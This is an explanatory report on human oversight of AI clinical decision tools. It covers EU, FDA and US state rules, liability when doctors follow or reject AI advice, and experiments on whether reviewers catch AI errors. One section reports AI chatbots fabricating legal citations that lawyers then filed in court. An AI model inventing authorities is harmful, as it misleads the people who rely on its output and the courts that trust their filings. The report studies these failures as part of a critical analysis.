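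The doctor breaks neither article, because the duties fall on the developer and the hospital. Whether the hospital breaks Article 26 may depend on the developer's instructions. If they require users to open each record before approving it, a hospital that lets its doctors approve in bulk isn't following them. If they don't cover this, a regulator would have to argue that a doctor with 200 cases and no time lacks "support", or that a screen with a "select all" button wasn't designed for effective oversight. Both arguments seem reasonable, but no court has ruled on them, and none will soon, because the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

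### When the clinician's review replaces the regulator's

American federal law approaches the matter from the side of the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. Two law firms' analyses, Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, set out the four criteria, all of which software must meet to stay outside device regulation:

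1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is meant to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
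4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that looks for bleeding in head scans fails the first criterion. A tool that proposes chemotherapy from a patient's written record could meet all four. The exemption covers only tools for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software meant for patients or their carers.

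The fourth criterion justifies the exemption, because Congress in effect accepted the clinician's review as a substitute for the FDA's. Normally the FDA checks a device so that its users don't have to. A clinician who can see why the software suggests a drug, and can compare those reasons with what she knows about the patient, can do some of that checking herself in each case. If the reasons are hidden from her, nobody has checked the recommendation.

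However, the criteria concern the software's intended use and don't require anyone to carry out the review that justifies the exemption. The doctor can approve 200 recommendations unread and the tool is still exempt, provided that its developer intended her to be able to check them. A developer that advertised one-click approval of the whole list would have a harder time claiming that it didn't intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

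In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it reads these criteria. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate, meaning it doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against such software if it meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter give the example of a tool that drafts a treatment plan, possibly with medication, for a patient with cognitive impairment. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the plan. The FDA still oversees software that predicts an emergency in the next 24 hours or analyses an image to reach its recommendation.

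Developers have some reason to be confused. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that both versions of the guidance say software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The National Law Review adds that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. In practice, the developer will judge first. If it wrongly decides that only one option is appropriate, the doctor might see one regimen instead of three, and nothing on the screen shows that there are others. A list at least reminds her that she has a choice, though many doctors would pick the first option.

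The two firms also describe the guidance's treatment of automation bias differently. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA removed its discussion of the subject, while Cooley says the FDA moved its reference to the fourth criterion. Both may be right, since the passage that Arnold & Porter cite from the 2022 version belonged to the third criterion. If Cooley is right, the reference is now where it fits best, because automation bias can stop a clinician from reviewing the basis of a recommendation even when she is free to do so. Cooley also criticizes the FDA for supporting the concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. That criticism of the footnote is fair, but a good deal of later research supports the concern, including the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey.

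### Three state laws

State legislatures have been more willing to tell the reviewer what to do. Of three recent laws, two apply to health insurers and one to hospitals and clinics. Health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, often through prior authorisation, where a doctor must ask the insurer before treating.

| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | California AB 1979 |
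|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Health plans and insurers, and companies that review requests for them | Health insurers | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
| Decisions it covers | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Denying claims or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity | Any care informed by clinical decision support |
| What the person must do | Review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment | Nothing specific; the organisation must take reasonable steps so that she *can* use independent judgment |
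| What software may not do | Deny, delay or change care | The law does not mention software | Perform by itself a clinical function that requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in one |
| In force | January 2025 | After 30 June 2026 | January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is the most specific about what the reviewer must look at, and lists three things. An insurer's doctor who refuses 200 requests unread plainly breaks the rule, because she has considered none of them. An auditor can check part of her compliance fairly easily by finding out whether she opened the record. A refusal letter to the treating doctor must carry the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so she may have to explain one of her 200 decisions to a colleague who has examined the patient. In its guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence,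 Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the California Department of Insurance reminds insurers that they must keep their tools open to inspection and periodically review how the tools perform. Neither the law nor the guidance sets a minimum time for a review.

SB 1120 treats approvals more leniently than refusals. It bans software from deciding to refuse, delay or change care, but staff without a medical licence may approve a request. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which could be read to include approvals, but the law as a whole is aimed at refusals. AllotNet's rule for humanitarian aid is also more lenient towards approvals.

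Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial of a claim or prior authorisation over medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier version would have barred insurers from using AI to deny claims or prior authorisations. The final version doesn't mention AI, so an insurer may let software recommend denials as long as its director reviews each one. But "any other source" also covers a nurse or an outside contractor whose recommendations the director might approve without scrutiny, and an insurer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software isn't really AI.

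Refusing 200 claims with one click is a clear breach in Arizona, perhaps the clearest under any rule discussed here. If the director instead opened each file for ten seconds, he would finish all 200 in just over half an hour and would arguably have reviewed them individually. A regulator would then have to show that ten seconds isn't enough for independent medical judgment. The section on what happens when systems propose faster than people can review covers how fast insurers' doctors work in practice.

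Legislators weakened California's AB 1979 before the governor signed it on 30 September. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April 2026 version, which required a hospital to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on it. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators first reduced the second duty to taking reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" such judgment. They then removed the ban on decisions based solely on the output. In May, Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, written for the California Hospital Association, had urged legislators to vote no unless they amended the bill. The association's *Bill Tracker* lists its position on the amended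 version as neutral.

The doctor's case depends on these few words. Under the April version, her hospital would have been in breach, since she exercised no judgment on any of the 200. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, the hospital can answer that she kept the ability to judge and didn't use it. A regulator could reply that she had no such ability because she had no time to use it. A separate ban covers AI that independently performs a function reserved for licensed professionals, and software whose treatment orders nobody reads comes close to that. But the law doesn't define "independently", and the hospital would argue that the doctor's click means the software didn't act independently.

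Older law may pose a greater risk to the doctor. The Medical Board of California notes that physicians must meet the standard of care whether or not they use AI, which means acting with the skill and care of a reasonably careful physician in the same situation. They also need an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication before they prescribe. The examination doesn't have to be in person, but they can hardly meet either requirement by approving a list. The next section covers the doctor's possible liability to a patient harmed by one of the 200. AB 1979 as enacted depends mainly on a human in the loop, although Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, warned that this is no panacea and cited a study in which a biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent.

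### Green's case for overseeing the institution instead

Green would expect most of these rules to fall short, even if everyone obeyed them. He objects that lawmakers assume people can check the software's advice, when most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Explanations from the software can make oversight worse by persuading people to trust a wrong answer. Green mentions some of the contrary evidence, including that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. But he thinks the task is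 inherently awkward, because agencies usually buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to catch its errors.

Green also argues that promising human review is itself harmful, because it makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame to lower-level staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief called the investigative work "sloppy", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green doesn't excuse them, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

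This second objection fits *Loomis* well, because the court put the whole burden on the judge's discretion. It fits the AI Act less well, because Articles 14 and 26 put duties on the developer and the deployer. But those duties are mostly to give somebody the means to oversee the system, and a hospital can provide the training and the override button without ever finding out whether its doctors catch errors.

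Green's alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, a government agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify the choice in a written report. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is well tested, software can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In cases between these, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments show that people make better decisions with it. The agency would test the combination on laypeople first and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it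 after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the system until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

Under this approach, the argument over the 200 recommendations would happen much earlier. The hospital would have to test whether its doctors, with this screen and this workload, catch the tool's mistakes. If the doctors approved recommendations in bulk during the test, the hospital couldn't count their approval as a safeguard. It could give them fewer cases or redesign the screen. For simple, well-tested recommendations, it might decide that a doctor's signature adds nothing and stop requiring one, although laws that reserve clinical decisions for licensed professionals would often prevent that.

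The proposal has drawbacks that Green discusses less. Trials take time and money, and they delay tools that would help patients. Refusing an algorithm also leaves decisions to the people who make them now, whose errors can be just as serious. The second stage is also hard to apply in medicine. A city department answers to a council, but a private hospital has no elected body that could approve its software. The closest equivalent is a governance committee of the kind AMIA recommends, which the hospital itself appoints.

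## Who answers when AI-supported advice causes harm?

A duty to review sets out what the doctor must do before she signs, but it rarely determines who pays if the treatment harms the patient. Compensation claims rest on older law, mainly negligence and product liability, and few courts have applied either to AI. The man with bowel cancer is a useful test case because either of two opposite mistakes could give him the same overdose.

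In the first version, described earlier, the tool proposes a full dose based on last year's kidney result, and the oncologist signs without noticing the date. A test from last week shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. In the second version, the tool uses the new result and proposes a lower dose, but the oncologist thinks this is too cautious and orders the full dose. In both versions, the patient ends up in intensive care, and he sues in England.

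### The oncologist followed wrong advice

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the oncologist owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the required standard, and that this caused his injury. She clearly owed him a duty. English courts judge the standard by the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. The later Bolitho case added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

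In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry specialists, published its final statement on liability for AI harms. The Taskforce concludes that existing English law can handle most of these claims. The statement isn't binding, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), courts are likely to take it into account. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Bolam test still applies, and that a professional who doesn't understand a tool or fails to oversee its output may be found negligent.

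The oncologist's case therefore depends on whether responsible oncologists would sign for this drug without checking the date of the kidney test. If they wouldn't, she probably loses. Causation is easy to prove, because last week's result was in the record and would have led her to cut the dose. But if the screen showed the kidney result without a date and she had no reason to doubt it, she may have relied on the tool reasonably, in which case the claim against her fails even though the patient suffered the same harm.

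The hospital can be liable in several ways. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's negligence, so the patient must first show that the oncologist was at fault. The hospital can't be vicariously liable for the software, which isn't a legal person. But a hospital also owes patients a duty of its own that it can't pass to anyone else. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, repeats the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. The patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing the tool or training its staff.

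The hospital's own duty matters most when the oncologist reasonably relied on the tool. In Mishcon de Reya's view, the hospital would probably be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the tool. Clyde & Co suggests that when a careful clinician follows wrong output, the patient may have to pursue the developer instead. English courts have not settled the point, which could determine whether some patients receive any compensation.

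The patient could also sue the developer in negligence. In the Taskforce's example about scans, a developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. The old kidney result fits these conditions well. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, a claim against that company is less likely to succeed. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

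Proving what happened inside the software may be difficult. The Taskforce suggests that if the developer should have logged which test result the tool used and didn't, a court could view the patient's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Where several careless parties contributed to an injury, a court might also accept that each made a "material contribution", without proof that the injury would have been avoided if that party had not made a mistake. This patient doesn't need that rule, because a date check by either the software or the oncologist would have prevented the overdose.

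Product liability is strict, so the patient has to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods. It probably covers software built into an infusion pump, but probably not the same dose calculation running on a hospital server. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, add that the Act assesses defects at the time of supply, so later updates aren't considered. They expect patients to keep suing the clinician and her employer, because that claim is cheaper, needs less evidence and leads to a defendant who can pay.

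A hospital that pays compensation can try to recover some of the money from the developer, either under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 or through an indemnity in the purchase contract. But the contract may also limit or prevent recovery. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that some AI providers use clauses that limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform.

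### The oncologist rejected correct advice

In the second version, the oncologist needs a responsible body of opinion that would support a full dose for a man with failing kidneys, and she is unlikely to find one. She would have been negligent even without the software, but now there is a record that it warned her.

The warning also helps the patient prove causation, because the lower dose the clinician should have given is on file. Causation would be harder to prove if the clinician had never opened the tool because, as Clyde & Co note, it may be difficult to reconstruct what the AI would have produced. The Taskforce thinks failing to use AI could itself be negligent, for example if a radiologist does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours.

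| Who might be liable | She followed wrong advice | She rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | Yes, if responsible colleagues would have checked the date | Yes, unless responsible opinion supports the full dose |
| Hospital | Yes, if she was negligent; possibly even if she wasn't | Yes, if she was negligent |
| Developer, in England | Possibly in negligence; probably not under strict liability | Very unlikely |
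| Developer, under the new EU rules | Yes, if the tool was defective | Very unlikely |

The developer avoids liability in the second version because its product worked. The patient might still have an argument if the tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians learned to ignore it, but he would have to show that the false alarms were a defect and that they explained the clinician's decision.

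### Should the developer pay more often?

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that doctors become the obvious target for a claim if they follow bad AI advice, and may face allegations of negligence if they reject good advice. Medical Protection defends doctors against such claims and has over 300,000 members, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. Doctors are also less exposed than this argument suggests, because a wrong choice is negligent only if no responsible body of opinion would support it.

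The paper's two invented cases show why the complaint is still persuasive. In one, a GP follows an AI recommendation to raise a woman's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, shortly after she has had diarrhoea and vomiting, and she suffers a severe bleed. In the other, a radiologist, reassured by software that found nothing on a chest X-ray, reports no significant abnormality, and six months later the patient has incurable lung cancer. Medical Protection wants developers to share the liability with clinicians, and urges the government to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability.

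The Taskforce's confidence in existing law doesn't really answer Medical Protection's complaint. The Taskforce considered whether English law allows someone to be held responsible, and usually it does. Medical Protection objects that the law makes it too easy to hold the same party responsible each time. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* makes a related argument that developers who don't expect to pay for wrong output have little reason to make their systems safer than profit requires. The paper adds that a lawsuit harms clinicians professionally and personally even when their employer pays.

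Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, warns against blaming only the manufacturer. Negligence law lets a court look at everyone involved, including the procurement staff who should have assessed the tool. But she concedes that without decided cases, nobody knows what standard doctors, hospitals and developers have to meet.

The EU has chosen strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly includes standalone software. It covers harm from later updates and from what a system learns after sale, and developers can't exclude their liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, provided it is at least probable. The oncologist's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the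 two may later dispute how to divide the compensation between them.

The patient's claim still requires a defect, and a wrong recommendation isn't always one. A tool that ignores the date of a kidney test looks defective, but one that makes good predictions overall may not be defective just because it is wrong about one patient. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. The Directive also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so software already in hospitals mostly stays under the old rules.

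Medical Protection expects the Directive to apply in Northern Ireland from the same date. Patients in Belfast and Liverpool could then have different claims against the same developer. In Great Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing product liability and plans to consult in the second half of 2026.

### Who deserves the blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there can be nobody to blame when a machine that learns causes harm. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it or predict what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour through learning, its makers and users may be able to do neither.

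The first version of the cancer case isn't such a gap, because the developer could have programmed a date check, the hospital could have tested for old results, and the oncologist could have looked. Matthias's argument would fit better if the tool had learned an obscure pattern that nobody could have found beforehand. English law has a similar gap. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

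The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people blame someone too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator can take the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. The oncologist is in this position because her name is on the order.

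Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to legal liability and call such clinicians "liability sinks", after the heat sinks that draw unwanted heat out of machines. They compare clinicians to drivers of Tesla cars, whose Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact in many collisions. The comparison is stronger for the doctors imagined in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) than for an oncologist who could have taken five minutes to check the record. The imagined doctors' clinic reduces them to checking an AI's output, then gives them more patients because checking is quick. They end up approving nearly everything and take the blame for a workflow that the clinic designed.

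So far "liability sink" is mostly a prediction. Medical Protection's cases are hypothetical, and it says the real volume of claims may take years to emerge. In an English hospital, the employer would usually pay a claim, not the clinician. But when Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers in one NHS trust for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, they found that clinicians already felt ultimately liable for outcomes while relying on AI-generated information.

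In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions that can be used to decide whether blaming the clinician is fair. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system can understand what it does and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

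In the first version, tracking fails because the tool doesn't respond to the patient's failing kidneys. Whether the outcome traces back to the oncologist depends on what she knew. If the hospital had told her that the tool accepts old results, she could fairly be blamed for not checking. If nobody had told her, the people who knew, or who should have tested the tool, are better candidates for blame. In the second version, the software responded to the right fact and she understood the warning, so the blame is mostly hers. A court could find her negligent in both versions, but this account distinguishes them by how much control she had.

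### The case against "clinician in the loop"

*Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in the BMJ (Toro-Tobon, 2026), argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't reliably catch a complex system's mistakes while caring for patients. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

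The usual reply is that patients need a named professional they can hold to account. They didn't choose the software, and its developer may be abroad or insolvent, as Phillips points out. A doctor can explain her decision in person, and her regulator can stop her from practising. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* notes that no comparable mechanism exists for software companies. According to Medical Brief, even Medical Protection's guidance relies on a clinician to validate and sign off AI output.

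This is a good reason to keep a named doctor, but she can answer to the patient without bearing the whole cost of a defect she could not have found.

### What experiments show about blame

Experiments suggest that jurors don't blame doctors equally for following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system advised her doctor to give either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the advice was bad when the doctor accepted it and good when the doctor rejected it.

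Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts lean heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Participants in both studies rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. A higher score therefore suggests a lower risk of liability:

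| Participants | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

The most telling comparison is between the first and last columns, where the patient received the standard dose and came to harm. The two cases differ only in whether the AI had recommended that dose. In 2020, American adults rated the doctor 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised something else. By 2023 the difference had fallen to 0.42 points. The question was worded a little differently in the later study, which may explain part of the change.

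Neither study offers much support for the fear that following AI advice gets doctors into legal trouble. Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in every group. But reading one story about one drug is very different from a trial, where jurors hear experts and argue with each other, and English negligence cases don't normally have a jury.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the bleed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had found it, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. A radiologist who considers overruling the software therefore has reason to worry about being held liable, even when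 she is confident that it is wrong.

The person in charge may see her own responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the six options, depending on their group, though they could also reject them all. In the last situation, every option led to a crash.

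People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option didn't shift that responsibility to the developer, whom all the groups held about equally responsible. The paper is inconsistent about whether ratings of the AI changed. Only the one-option group made better decisions than the others, so restricting options improved safety only when it left people no real choice.

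The participants weren't trained overseers, and no real crash was possible. People can also feel less responsible without being less responsible. Still, an oncologist who sees one draft order and has no time to work out an alternative is in a similar position. She can reject the order, but the participants had that option too and hardly ever used it.

### When courts punish the person who signed

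Courts that punish lawyers for filing invented citations are the clearest example of institutions holding decision-makers to their duty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must ensure their filings are accurate.

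Other courts have gone further. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT, because she thought fines weren't deterring the practice. That September a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The High Court in London referred a solicitor to his regulator after his client had done the legal research with AI and 18 of the 45 authorities they cited didn't exist.

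Courts can be this strict because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and the judge can check it just as quickly. The lawyer also chose to use the tool, or to trust somebody who did, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. The oncologist's task is harder because she cannot simply look up whether a dose is right for this patient. She also may not have chosen the software.

Invented citations kept appearing even though they were easy to check and submitting them risked punishment. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 500 cases worldwide involving material that AI had made up, many of them brought by people without a lawyer.

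## Do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Lawyers can check a citation by looking it up, yet many have failed to do so. Doctors, caseworkers and judges who review AI advice rarely have such a simple check, so we need experiments and field data to measure how many wrong recommendations they catch. Reviewers who change wrong recommendations will sometimes change right ones too, and both affect how many final decisions are wrong.

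### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an adviser system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct recommendations. Afterwards, the mistakes that remain are the errors she missed plus the new ones she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the errors (*d* = 50%) and spoils one correct recommendation in fifty (*f* = 2%). This is what she does to 1,000 recommendations, rounded to whole numbers, as the system gets better:

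| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Correct recommendations she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The reviewer's checks lower a 5 per cent error rate to 4.4 per cent but raise a 2 per cent error rate to about 3.0 per cent. She works the same way in both cases, but the better system gives her fewer errors to correct and slightly more good recommendations to wrongly change. Her review makes no difference to the error rate when the system's own error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of wrong recommendations she corrects and *f* is the share of good ones she wrongly changes. Here that is just under 4 per cent. A software update that makes the system more accurate can therefore turn a reviewer who protects patients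 into one who harms them, and a hospital that tested her only with the old version wouldn't know.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. A reviewer who stops one fatal overdose but causes twenty needless phone calls to the pharmacy has raised the error count and is still well worth having. The formula also assumes that each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the example assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same as the system improves, which they probably don't. The errors that a better system still makes may be harder to spot, which would lower *d*, while a reviewer who trusts the system more may override it less, which would lower *f*. A reviewer also can't catch much if the system makes the same mistakes she does. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) deals with this danger in language models, where a doctor who tells the software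 what she suspects may get her own error back as advice.

Few studies report enough to work out both *d* and *f*. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) does. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease without help. They could change their answers after seeing those of a system called CORA, which cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

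The published counts imply, however, that CORA's own answer was right in 87.5 per cent of cases. The physicians ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in about a tenth of the cases where it was right. By the formula, the physicians' error rate was 17.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for CORA alone. They did better with the software than without it, but would have done better still by copying its answers. These were exam-style questions, and nobody had asked the physicians to check CORA's answers, so the figures don't carry over to a clinic. But the result was similar in Google's study of physicians who edited drafted consultations, where the edits worsened the software's diagnosis about three times as often as they improved it.

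Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians who started with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported the wrong advice, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and questions with persuasive citations may have been harder to begin with.

Overrides can be risky even when the doctor feels sure. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the software's diagnosis. It differed from their own in 499 cases, and they rejected it in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those 104. The software may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so the clinicians did not necessarily reject good advice in all of them.

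### When the software makes its own mistakes

Doctors can do much better than the advice they receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used six complex cases to ask 228 American critical care physicians how they would treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians had to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The advice came from a model trained on hospital records, not a language model. Its recommendations for past patients had looked better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case.

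A panel of five experts rated the possible treatments beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3 per cent of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, their choice would have been optimal in only 31.8 per cent. Physicians without advice chose optimally in 47.1 per cent, and the difference between them and the advised group could be due to chance.

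The physicians chose the exact treatment recommended about as often when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they more often chose something close to it, such as the same drugs with less fluid, and these similar treatments were much more likely to be optimal than less similar ones. A physician who overrides advice in this way is still using it as a starting point. A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

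A doctor whose diagnosis matches wrong advice may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them only in some, chosen at random. When its suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of consultations if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't, after statistical adjustment. Much of the agreement therefore came from mistakes that doctors also made without seeing the suggestion. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with the software's maker, Medsys AI.

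The form of the advice seems to matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with uncorrected diagnoses from GPT-4. When radiologists saw a single diagnosis and it was wrong, they gave the same one in 25 to 31 per cent of cases if it came with little or no explanation, and in 30 per cent if it came with step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they matched it in 63 to 80 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 made different errors in each format, and those at the top of the lists may have been more believable.

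### When researchers plant the mistakes

Good software makes too few errors to study in a small experiment, so researchers often add their own. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained a deliberate and clinically significant error. Physicians who also saw cues about each recommendation's reliability scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So physicians without the cues missed things that the cues could have helped them notice. But every physician in the trial faced the planted errors, so the trial can't measure how much damage the errors did.

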